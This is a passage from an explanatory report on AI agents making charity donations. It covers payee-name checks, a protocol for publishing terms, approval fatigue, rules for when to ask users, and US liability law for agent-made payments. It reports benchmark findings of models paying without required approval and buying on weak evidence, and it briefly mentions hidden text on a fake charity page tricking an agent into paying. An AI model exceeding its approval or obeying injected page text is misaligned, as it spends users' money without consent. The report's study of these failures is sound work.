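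*Let AI Bring Donors to You*, by the donation processor Click & Pledge, describes a tool called AGIve that automates part of this check. Before the agent offers a donation link, it compares three records: a file on the charity's website, an entry in the domain name system that only someone who controls the web address can add, and the company's registry of clients. The link then opens a filled-in form on the charity's site.

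The first two records show that the same person controls the website and its address, which would also be true of a fraudster's site. The registry therefore matters most, and its value depends on how carefully Click & Pledge checks its clients. A charity that uses another payment company won't be in the registry, so a failed match is no reason for suspicion.

The tool also doesn't check that the form matches what the user asked for. In the company's illustration, a donor asks to give $100 to a youth programme, and the form is filled in with $100 a month.

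Once the agent knows which charity the user means, it has to find out who will legally receive the gift. If the page mentions two organisations, the legal recipient is usually the one that issues the tax receipt.

### Payee-name checks in bank transfers

For some bank transfers, the agent can have the recipient's bank check the recipient's name. Britain's Confirmation of Payee, which the payments operator Pay.UK launched in 2020, compares the name the payer enters with the name on the account and shows the payer the result before they confirm the payment.

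The European Union required euro-area banks to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, from 9 October 2025. It is free, and banks must run the check before the payer can authorise the transfer. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible answers, which are much the same as the British ones.

| Answer | What the payer sees | What an agent should do |
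|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | Continue with the other checks |
| Close match | The name registered to the account | Compare that name with the charity register |
| No match | A warning that the money may go to somebody else | Stop and tell the user |
| Verification not possible | A notice that the bank couldn't check | Confirm the account another way |

The payer can continue after any of these answers, because European law forbids banks from blocking a payment because of the check. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* says that payers who continue after a mismatch accept full responsibility. An agent shouldn't accept that responsibility for the user without asking.

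The British check seems to have reduced mistakes. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that the check covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, and that banks make over 2 million checks a day. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, written by a member of the team that built the service, reports that claims to recover money sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of payments since the launch. Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee the journey so far* puts the fall at 53%. Both figures compare periods before and after the launch, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

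There is less evidence on the European service. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes a February 2026 survey in which 68% of people in Latvia said they had noticed the check. Half of those said such checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Both figures rely on people's memories, and nobody counted the incorrect transfers.

ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* reports that 60% of checks in Luxembourg gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while the other 7% were not possible. At those rates, an agent that paid only after a full match would stop 40% of the time. Many of the payments it stopped would probably be harmless, since a charity's account may be in its legal name while its donors know it by another.

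### Why a perfect match can still miss the fund

If the donation page gives a fund's bank details and the agent copies both the name and the account number from it, the bank will report a match, because both belong to the fund. The bank can't tell that the user meant to give to the food bank.

The agent will learn more if it enters the food bank's legal name from the charity register. The fund's account should then produce a "no match" warning, and the agent can ask the user about it. So the agent should always take the name from a source other than the page that supplied the account number.

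Even then, the check covers only the first transfer. If the user knowingly pays the fund, the name will match, and the fund can still send the money to another charity weeks later. Name checks have a similar limit against fraud. In Britain, losses from scams in which victims made the payment themselves rose 19% to £576.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). The banking trade body UK Finance found that fraud was concentrated in "malicious payee" scams, where the victim pays a correctly identified recipient who then disappears. A fund that lawfully redirects a gift is not committing fraud, but a name check misses both because the payee's name is correct.

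European law partly deals with payment companies that hold one account for many recipients. The payer can supply extra details, and the company must confirm whether the intended recipient is one of those recipients. This check could help a donor whose gift goes through a processor that collects for the food bank. It wouldn't help with a fund that owns the money in its account, because the fund isn't holding it for the food bank.

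When a payment initiation company starts a bank transfer for the user and supplies the payee's details, the same law requires the company to ensure those details are correct. This matters for agents because a user who pays this way may never type the recipient's name. Neither the British nor the European check covers card payments, which many donation pages use.

American law gives less weight to the name. Section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states have adopted, covers payment orders whose name and account number identify different people. Under Minnesota's version, *Misdescription of Beneficiary* (Minnesota Statutes), the recipient's bank may rely on the number if it doesn't know about the conflict. LexisNexis (2019) explains that the bank keeps this protection even if it negligently missed the conflict. The rule is meant to let banks process wire transfers automatically.

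If an agent wires $5,000 to "Springfield Food Bank" using an account number from a fraudulent page, the bank may credit the fraudster's account even though the order names the food bank. The rule that allows this mainly affects wires and business payments, because a separate federal law governs most other electronic transfers by consumers. Before wiring money, an agent should therefore confirm the account number with the charity, using contact details from the charity register.

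### Finding and reading the terms

An agent first has to find the right document, which may belong to the platform, the fund or the payment processor. It should then look for any wording that lets somebody else choose the recipient, such as a fund describing the gift as a "recommendation" or explaining what happens if it is "unable to deliver" the money. The length of a policy is less of a problem, because an agent can read it much faster than a donor can.

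The Legal Context Protocol is an open standard that makes such documents easier to find. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large dispute-resolution service, and the company Integra Ledger maintain it. They launched it in June 2026, mainly for agents that buy things for businesses.

A seller publishes a small file at a standard location on its website. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only that the file link to the terms, which must be in a separate document the agent can download. The seller can also publish a hash of that document. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the agent checks the terms against the hash before it commits, and the hash then goes into the payment record. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. A donor could use the copy and the recorded hash to prove what a fund's policy was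 on the day of the gift, even if the fund had since rewritten it.

Whether the Legal Context Protocol pauses a payment depends on an optional buyer policy, a set of rules in the agent's own software. The protocol's *Buyer Policy* recommends that these rules pause the agent before it signs in certain cases, such as a first transaction with a new counterparty or a commitment above a set amount. A person or a supervising agent can then approve. Because the policy is optional, descriptions of the protocol differ. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves, while the American Arbitration Association writes that it is "not a checkpoint in the transaction" and doesn't block deals.

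One of the Legal Context Protocol's worked examples requires a person's approval above $10,000. A $100 gift would not reach that limit, so the rule about new counterparties would be more useful to a donor, because it would pause the agent before its first gift to an unfamiliar fund.

The buyer policy wouldn't detect the fund's power to choose another charity, though. To protect against text that manipulates the agent, the policy software reads only structured entries such as the amount, the jurisdiction and the method for resolving disputes. It ignores the prose of the terms, where a redirection clause would be. The agent's language model could still read the clause and warn the user, but the policy software is the part of the system that can halt the payment.

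The Legal Context Protocol's format allows new entries, so platforms could add an entry for the legal recipient or for redirection. But the standard advises software to ignore entries it doesn't recognise, so an older agent could download a clear warning about redirection and still pay. AP2 takes the safer approach of rejecting a payment that contains an unfamiliar limit.

Reading the terms may also have legal consequences. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1* treats an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead as having consented to them. That page is only advisory, and a court might disagree. Still, an agent that finds a redirection clause should tell the user before it pays, because the fund could later argue that the user accepted the clause.

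### Standing, total and receipt

The agent should check the standing of both the charity and the payee of record in federal and state records. A charity can be tax-exempt and still lose its good standing with California, as World Central Kitchen did over late paperwork.

Tax returns can show other warning signs, such as the small share of its assets that the SDG Impact Fund gave out in grants. But returns often describe a year that ended many months ago, and private companies like Flipcause don't publish theirs. A good record therefore doesn't guarantee that the money is safe.

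Ordinary software can compare the total with the user's instruction more reliably than a language model can, because the comparison is simple arithmetic. The software should check the amount, the tip, the currency and the frequency separately. Checking only the amount would have missed the error in Click & Pledge's illustration, because the first charge of a $100 monthly donation is also $100.

The receipt arrives after the payment, but it can still reveal a mistake. Donors to donor-advised funds need a receipt with the phrase "exclusive legal control" to claim a deduction. If that phrase appears on a receipt for a gift to the food bank, the agent has probably paid such a fund without realising it. The agent should tell the user and look for a way to give to the food bank directly before the next gift.

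To find out whether the money arrived, the agent has to wait until the platform's payment deadline and then ask. It should ask the platform before the charity, because the charity may not be able to answer if the platform sent a combined payment or withheld the donor's name.

### How reliably models do this kind of work

An agent can collect all the right facts and still make the wrong payment. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon) on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Each model tried each task eight times.

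In one task, the model had to distribute $40,000 among the partners in a business. Every attempt used the correct asset values and paid out exactly $40,000. Opus and Sol each divided the money correctly in all eight attempts, Grok in one of eight and Gemini in none. The 15 failed attempts all produced the same payments, apparently because the models left out a $275 debt owed to the business. One recipient got $165 too much, and two others got $96.25 and $68.75 too little.

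Checking only the total would have missed this error. If a user asks an agent to divide $300 among three food banks according to how many people each one serves, the software has to check each share as well as the total.

All four models had trouble with fees. In another task, they had to credit a customer for two returned payments and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the model subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged the fees again. A donor's agent could make a similar mistake by increasing a gift to cover the card fee and also ticking the form's box to cover it.

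The models also didn't always wait for permission. Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which the agent needed approval for a particular payment. Among the attempts that reached payment, Gemini broke the approval rule in 17 of 64, Sol in 13 of 63 and Opus in 11 of 61. Most of these payments had no approval, and the others were for the wrong amount. Grok had no violations in 67 attempts, although it did badly on the partnership task. This is a good reason for the wallet or bank to hold the payment until the user approves, so that the user relies less on the agent to follow the rule.

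An agent that finds a problem may also fail to act on it. In the 25 tasks that gave the agent a single instruction, the models reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of those (about 30%). An agent might likewise work out that a donation page sends money to a fund but not tell the user.

Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. That is reasonable for banking, but most of Bank-World's tasks are more complicated than a single donation, so the failure rates don't apply directly to donations. Bank-World also gives the agent the bank's records, while a donor's agent has to find its evidence on the open web, where some pages may be fraudulent.

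There may be no published test yet of whether agents can identify a charity's legal recipient or find a redirection clause in a platform's terms. *Loyal Agent Evals* comes closer than Bank-World, because its April 2026 run evaluated AI against fiduciary duties in 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could make donation pages that look alike but pay different bodies, show the redirection clause on some pages and put it behind a link on others, and count how often the agent names the right payee before it pays. They would also need pages that pay the charity directly, because users would soon ignore an agent that raised an alarm about every gift.

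## Whether notices and requests for consent work on people

An agent that finds a fund behind the food bank's page can tell the user and ask what to do, but this helps only if the user reads the message, understands it and makes a real choice. Research so far is discouraging about labels and routine approval prompts. Some indirect evidence suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional question about what will actually happen.

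### What donors assume before anyone tells them

Regulators have complained for years that donation platforms confuse donors. According to NonProfit PRO's *Donors Trust Online Giving Platforms, Assume Nonprofits Approved Their Pages, Data Shows*, the confusion was speculation until BBB's Give.org, a charity evaluator, surveyed more than 1,500 American adults in May 2026 (margin of error 2.5 percentage points).

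*Online Giving Platforms and Donor Expectations* (2026) reports survey answers about who creates and manages the content of charity pages. In the report's text, "1 in 5" respondents think the platform does this alone, but the figure is 12% in both its chart and Give.org's press release, *Trust in Giving Platforms Comes With Expectations of Accuracy* (2026).

| Group | The charity | The platform, but the charity can make changes | The platform alone | Don't know |
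|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Giving platform users | 48% | 28% | 12% | 12% |
| Gen Z (up to 27) | 45% | 32% | 9% | 14% |
| Millennials (28–44) | 47% | 29% | 10% | 14% |
| Gen X (45–60) | 41% | 24% | 14% | 21% |
| Boomers (61–79) | 31% | 13% | 15% | 41% |
| Matures (80 and over) | 29% | 20% | 10% | 41% |

Younger donors tend to assume that the charity is involved, while many older donors realize they don't know whether it is. A notice therefore often has to correct a younger donor's belief, which is harder than telling an older donor something new.

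These answers are about who runs the page, and the published results don't cover who legally receives the payment. A donor who thinks the food bank runs the page probably also thinks it receives the payment.

Some intermediaries also fall far short of donors' expectations about time and cost. Among platform users, 62% thought a gift should reach the charity within three days, but PayPal Giving Fund usually takes 15 to 45 days. Only 13% would accept total fees and tips above 15%. The 15% tip and 3% card fee in the food bank example exceed that.

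Donors also want openness about AI. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) surveyed 1,020 American donors in September, and 77.0% called transparency about AI "very important", up from 69.4% in 2024. Asked which uses of AI concerned them, 70.2% picked bots that pose as humans. The questions were about charities' use of AI, so the answers reveal little about what donors want from their own agents.

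The format of a question can also change the answers a lot. When Chappell and Koshy asked donors to rank six things that might make them comfortable with AI, 21.0% put "nothing would make me comfortable" first. Only 3% had ticked that option a year earlier, when it was part of a checklist. Surveys like these are better evidence of what donors say they value than of what they will do when a notice appears.

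### What a "Sponsored" label changed

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested disclosure on people choosing a book. Across both, 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose from a catalogue of 5,495 books, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways.

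| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Average score for identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Top of the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels roughly doubled people's ability to identify the promoted books, but reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study may have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of about 10 points. They also tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

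At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books, and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, even in the group that had seen the labels. Participants in that group apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

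The label may have been weak because of how the chatbots persuaded people. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and brief, flat descriptions of them, which a label on the sponsored book does not correct. Similarly, an agent could display an accurate notice about a fund but undermine it by casting doubt on the food bank's own website.

A neutral notice about a fund might work better than these labels because no salesperson is arguing against it. Readers could also reasonably see the label and still want the book, but a fund's power to choose another charity affects the gift itself, so donors have more reason to care about it.

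### How often people approve without looking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurements come from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands on a user's computer.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company run sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers stopped the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more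 prompts.

Fatigue explains the decline, but about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so asking less often won't be enough. The testers had none of their own work at risk, though, and people spending their own money might check more carefully. Anthropic was also promoting a replacement for the prompts, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

Part of the problem may be what the prompts show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. OpenAI has also found that users approve commands they don't fully understand, through lack of expertise, fatigue or both. A payment screen that doesn't name the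 payee of record has a similar fault.

Claude Code users are much more critical of the agent's plans, and reject 39% of them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They may reject some plans just to refine them, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among software practitioners, who looked harder at risky or unexpected requests. One described clicking through repeated prompts without reading them closely.

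In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant doing everyday tasks through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance. One group was asked to approve every action, and another only those that a model had flagged. The third group began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action.

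| Unrequested action | Approved every action | Approved flagged actions | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

These are the shares of prompts that people approved. In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and participants still approved 46% of them. Even if an agent detected every platform tip and fund, its user might still approve many of them.

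Some of the approvals may have been sensible, such as the call to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. But participants in the third group approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan can't explain why this group approved the most, partly because its participants saw only the actions that their own rules had left open. All three groups felt highly in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that the approvals are working.

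### A simple rule for when to ask

Since people have limited attention, an agent should save its questions for cases where the answer matters. As an illustration, it could ask when:

chance of a mismatch × sum at stake > cost of interrupting the user

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a mismatch, and an interruption is as bad for the user as losing $1. For a $100 gift, the expected loss is $5, so the agent should ask. For a $5 gift, the expected loss is 25 cents, so the agent can pay and report the details later. The break-even point is a $20 gift. These numbers are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them.

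The rule is a simplified version of one proposed by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how good the result will be if it acts now, and how good it will be on average after it hears the user's answer. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the cost of the question:

net value of asking = expected value after the answer − expected value of acting now − cost of the question

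In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, this method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The simple rule assumes that the user always catches the mismatch once the agent asks. If users caught only 13.6% of mismatches, as Anthropic's testers did, the question about the $100 gift would be worth 0.136 × $5, or 68 cents, which is less than the cost of the interruption. The question would be worth asking only if users caught at least 20% of mismatches, so making it clearer can matter as much as timing it better.

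The sum at stake matters too, because an agent that considers only its own uncertainty may ask about the wrong things. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared an agent that had a fixed budget of questions with a version of Dong and colleagues' method that measured how much an answer would reduce uncertainty but ignored how much was at stake. The two asked about equally often, but the agent with the budget chose more valuable questions. An agent using that version of the method might ask which email address to use for the receipt without ever mentioning the fund.

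The agent should also look up whatever it can before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, and points out that the person is free to help with something else while the agent searches on its own. The agent can also do other work while it waits for an answer.

### Changes that need consent whatever the sum

The rule would let an agent send $5 to a church whose teachings the user rejects and report it afterwards. The user would lose little money but might be very upset, and probably couldn't get the gift back. Some changes therefore need the user's consent in advance, however small the payment:

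- paying a different charity from the one the user named, unless the user has already chosen a backup
- paying a new payee of record that can redirect the gift
- turning a one-time gift into a recurring one
- giving the user's personal details to an organisation they don't expect to have them
- choosing a route that earns the agent's maker a commission

Small gifts also add up. With a 5% chance of a mismatch, an agent following the rule would never ask about a single $5 gift. But a user who gives $5 a week gives $260 a year, and 5% of that is $13. The agent should apply the rule to the whole arrangement and ask once at the start.

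People differ in how much they will let an agent do. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), 15 people imagined themselves as particular shoppers and judged 270 possible purchases of clothing and hotel stays. Their answers depended on the product information, whether they could undo the purchase, the price and any time pressure. Even when all of these were favourable, 37 of 63 judgments were against letting the agent buy automatically. Most gifts would lack at least one of these favourable conditions, because the donor can't undo them.

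After learning from 30 to 40 of a participant's judgments, a simple statistical model could predict further judgments for most participants. But for the one participant who judged every case, a model trained on judgments about clothing did badly at predicting those about hotels, and vice versa. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a user who lets it buy socks without asking will also let it give to charity without asking.

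The agent also needs help following a rule about asking the user. Shimizu and colleagues tested 16 AI models on similar purchases. In 60% of the cases where a model bought something despite weak evidence, it had noted that the evidence was missing or conflicting. A separate model that checked the evidence before each purchase stopped all of these purchases, and needed about a quarter as many confirmations as asking every time. The researchers haven't tried the check on real shops. For gifts, a similar check could enforce the list above.

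### A notice for the food bank gift

Suppose the agent has set the platform tip to zero and found that the food bank also takes gifts on its own website. It could show this notice, in which the fund's name and the figures are invented:

> Your $100 would go to Hometown Giving Fund, not directly to the food bank. The fund usually passes gifts on, but it can choose another charity. About $97 should arrive in 15 to 45 days.
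>
> You can give on the food bank's own website instead. About $97 would arrive within a week, and the fund would not be involved.
>
> [Give on the food bank's website] [Give through the fund] [Don't give]

A platform's terms might cover the same gift with this sentence, also invented: "Contributions are made to the Fund, which has exclusive legal control and may regrant them at its sole discretion." The sentence is accurate, but the user has to open a link to find it, realise that "the Fund" will receive the gift they are about to make to the food bank, and work out for themselves that they could give another way. Clicking "donate" counts as agreement even if they have done none of this.

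The PayPal settlement and California's rules already require platforms to disclose most of the facts in the notice. The notice mainly adds the direct alternative, which gives the user a practical reason to read the rest. The buttons also help because each one describes a result. A user who saw only "Approve" and "Cancel" might think that rejecting the fund meant canceling the gift.

The wording should come from a fixed template in the wallet's software, with the agent supplying only the facts. In Li's test of slanted questions, the one-sided version led to a worse product than the neutral version in 12 of 40 cases and never to a better product.

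No published study seems to have tested a notice like this on donors. Counting clicks would be a poor way to judge it, since people often approve things they don't want. A better test would be to ask donors a few minutes later who received their money and whether that organization could give it to someone else.

### Standing consent for repeated gifts

A user who gives $50 to the food bank every month can approve the arrangement once, but the permission should be narrow. In Yan's study, 114 of the 140 rules that participants set were "ask", which left each decision for later. The rules covered broad categories, such as spending money, that included both wanted and unwanted actions. Yan suggests that software could detect when a user keeps approving the same recipient and offer a rule for that recipient only, while new recipients would still need approval.

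For the food bank, the permission might read: "Give $50 a month through the food bank's own website until next December, and list each gift in my monthly summary." The agent should save the facts this consent was based on, including the payee of record, the fees, the schedule and any terms on redirection. Before each payment, it can check whether any of them have changed.

The agent should ask the user again if the payee changes, if somebody gains the power to redirect the money, or if the amount or frequency goes up. It should also ask if the food bank closes, merges or loses its charitable status, or if an earlier gift went elsewhere or never arrived. A rise in the card fee from 3% to 3.1% can go in the monthly summary.

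An urgent appeal shouldn't expand what the agent is allowed to give. If the food bank announces that a donor will match all gifts made before midnight, the agent can tell the user but shouldn't give an extra $50 without asking. Shimizu and colleagues found that when the evidence for a product was weak, signs of scarcity made people more cautious. The same signs made the models more likely to buy when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom.

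If nothing important has changed, the agent could announce each gift a few days ahead and let the user cancel it. Yan proposes a similar countdown for actions that people can reverse. For a gift, the countdown has to end before the agent pays. If something important has changed, the agent shouldn't treat silence as consent. It should skip the payment and wait for an answer.

The permission should also expire, because people tend to give agents more freedom over time. New Claude Code users let the agent work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. At a yearly renewal, the food bank's donor would see the $600 total and whether each gift arrived, then say whether they still want to give.

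## Who bears the loss when a payment was authorised but not what the user meant

A user connects a card to an agent and says, "Give $100 to the food bank." The agent pays $115 through a donation platform, and the gift goes to a fund. The user authorised the agent to pay, the platform charged what its form showed, and the fund issued a receipt. Nobody stole anything, so it is hard to say who should make up the difference between this payment and the one the user wanted.

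Mike Lozanoff, head of merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, raised the same problem for purchases. If an agent hallucinates and buys something the customer never requested, it isn't clear who has to fix it. "The rules here are not fully formed yet," he told Payments Dive. Wagman finds no rule for choosing among five parties who could take the loss: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the company whose model misread it, the seller whose own agent got worse terms accepted, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company that carried out the transaction.

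American law begins with the narrower question of whether the user authorised the payment. The test and the remedies differ between bank accounts and credit cards.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account. It covers debit cards and most ordinary bank transfers. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

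- Somebody other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

A consumer who reports such a transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks. The limit is $500 if the consumer reports it within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. A bank that thinks the consumer authorised the transfer has to prove it.

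An agent's mistake will usually fall under an exception. A transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of making transfers. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who does more than the consumer allowed. Under the comment, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If a woman lends her nephew a debit card for $100 of groceries and he spends $115, she can't recover the extra $15 from her bank.

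The exception covers a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, according to the text on Lexaris, a legislation database. An AI agent is neither, but this probably doesn't help the user. The company that runs the agent is an organisation, so a bank can treat it as the person who received the card. Or the bank can treat the agent as the user's own tool, in which case no one but the user initiated the transfer.

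The user has a better argument if the agent held only a one-time token, because the user never handed over the card. The bank could reply that a token is another means of making transfers.

The Consumer Bankers Association thinks the exception may leave consumers paying for their agents' mistakes. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns of the opposite risk, that AI tools could dramatically increase what banks owe. Both could be right, but about different payments. The exception is strongest when a user knowingly gave an agent access and the agent then made a mistake. The bank is more exposed if it can't prove that the user ever gave the agent access.

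The user has to notify the bank to stop being liable. Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not be enough, especially if the agent still has a working token.

Regulation E also has a fixed list of errors that a bank must investigate. A complaint about anything else doesn't trigger the procedure, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures*, and an agent's misunderstanding isn't on the list. The list does include a request for documents or clarification about a transfer, which a donor can use to find out that the payee of record was a fund.

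### Credit cards

Regulation Z covers credit cards. Under the test Congress wrote, quoted in an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, use of a card is unauthorised if the person using it lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Actual authority is what the cardholder permitted, and implied authority is what that permission reasonably includes. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives the seller good reason to believe that the person may use the card. State law determines whether a person has any of these kinds of authority, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*.

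The $15 tip may exceed the agent's actual authority, but a platform that receives a valid card token has good reason to think the agent is allowed to make the payment. The commentary also repeats the rule about family members and co-workers who exceed their authority. The user is therefore likely to be liable for the whole $115. If the payment were unauthorised, they would owe at most $50.

A claim of unauthorised use can also fail if the cardholder benefited. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a Connecticut appeals court held that a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting somebody else use his account couldn't claim unauthorised use. A card issuer might similarly argue that a donor benefited from a tax deduction, though that benefit is much less direct.

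Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, protects users against fraud more broadly than Regulation E. Its commentary covers a fraudster who obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction", while Regulation E's commentary mentions only a fraudster who obtained the access device. If hidden text on a fake charity page tricks an agent into paying, the fraudster may never have had the card, so Regulation Z's wording gives the user a clearer claim.

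Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods or services that never arrived. NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020) points out that Regulation E doesn't give this right. The right also covers goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* lists examples such as the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place.

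Only the agreement with the seller matters here. If the user wanted blue shoes and the agent ordered red ones, the seller fulfils that agreement by sending red ones. The user has a claim only if the seller sends something else, such as green ones.

A separate rule lets a cardholder take any claim they have against the seller to the card issuer. They must first try to settle it with the seller, and they can't claim more than they still owe for the purchase when they first complain. A cardholder who has already paid the bill in full therefore can't claim anything under this rule, although they may still be able to report a billing error. If the seller is bankrupt, the cardholder can go straight to the card issuer instead of joining the other creditors.

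These rights fit gifts badly because the charity owes the donor no goods or services. A donor could argue that the tip paid the platform for the service of passing on the gift. This argument is strongest if the platform kept the money or failed while holding it, as Flipcause did. It is weak if a fund sent the gift to another charity, as its terms allowed. A payment that buys something is easier to dispute if the donor never receives it, such as a ticket to a charity dinner that never takes place.

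### Contracts that an agent makes

A user whose bank won't refund the payment might try to undo the transaction with the platform. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that most states, though not New York, have adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review.

Section 14 makes it hard to escape a contract by arguing that no human read it. The Consumer Bankers Association quotes its rule that two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Under section 9, an order from a person's program counts as that person's own act. The agent could therefore bind the user to terms that make gifts final or let a fund choose another charity, though the user could still argue that the terms were deceptive.

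Section 10 can release an individual from a mistake they made while dealing with somebody else's program, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, somebody might type 1,000 instead of 100 on a site that has no confirmation screen. The individual must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from it. This right applies even if the site's terms exclude it.

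A donor has little to return, so that condition is easier to meet for a gift than for a purchase. The other requirements are harder to meet. Most donation forms show the total before the final click, which gives the agent a chance to correct a mistake. The mistake must also be the individual's own, but here the user gave the right instruction and the agent got it wrong. A court might treat the agent's mistake as the user's, or it might decide that the section protects only people who make the mistake themselves. A platform could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to a private gift, because it covers business, commercial and governmental dealings.

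Another rule in section 10 could become useful if signed mandates spread. If two parties agree to use a security procedure that detects errors in their messages and only one of them follows it, that party can cancel the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. A platform that agreed to check mandates but skipped the check might therefore have to return a $115 payment that exceeded a $100 limit.

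### The food bank gift, by payment method

The table covers three things that could go wrong after the user gives the agent access: the unwanted $15 tip, a fund that sends the remaining $97 to another charity, and a platform that fails before passing on the gift.

| How the agent paid | The $15 tip | $97 goes to another charity | The platform fails with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | No claim under Regulation E; ask the platform or the agent's maker | No claim on the bank if the terms allowed it | Perhaps a chargeback under the card network's rules |
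| Credit card | A weak claim, because the form showed the tip | No good claim if the terms allowed it | An arguable claim for a service the platform never delivered |
| Bank transfer | No claim under Regulation E; ask the platform or the agent's maker | No claim on the bank if the terms allowed it | A claim against the platform, without a card network's help |

Card networks offer more rights to reverse a card payment, known as chargeback rights, than federal law requires, and they don't hold cardholders liable for unauthorised payments. The result in every row would change if the user had told the bank or card issuer, before the payment, that the agent was no longer allowed to make payments. The $115 would be unauthorised, and the user could recover it.

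When an agent chooses how to pay, it also chooses what protection the user has. The Consumer Bankers Association is concerned that agents will pick cheaper methods that may lack the protections of cards, such as stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency like the dollar). An agent that avoids a 3% fee on a $100 gift saves $3, but the user could lose a way to recover the other $97.

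A refund can also hurt the charity. If the food bank has already received $97 and the user wins a dispute over the whole $115, the platform may try to recover the money from the food bank. The user should first ask the platform to refund only the tip, so the food bank keeps its gift.

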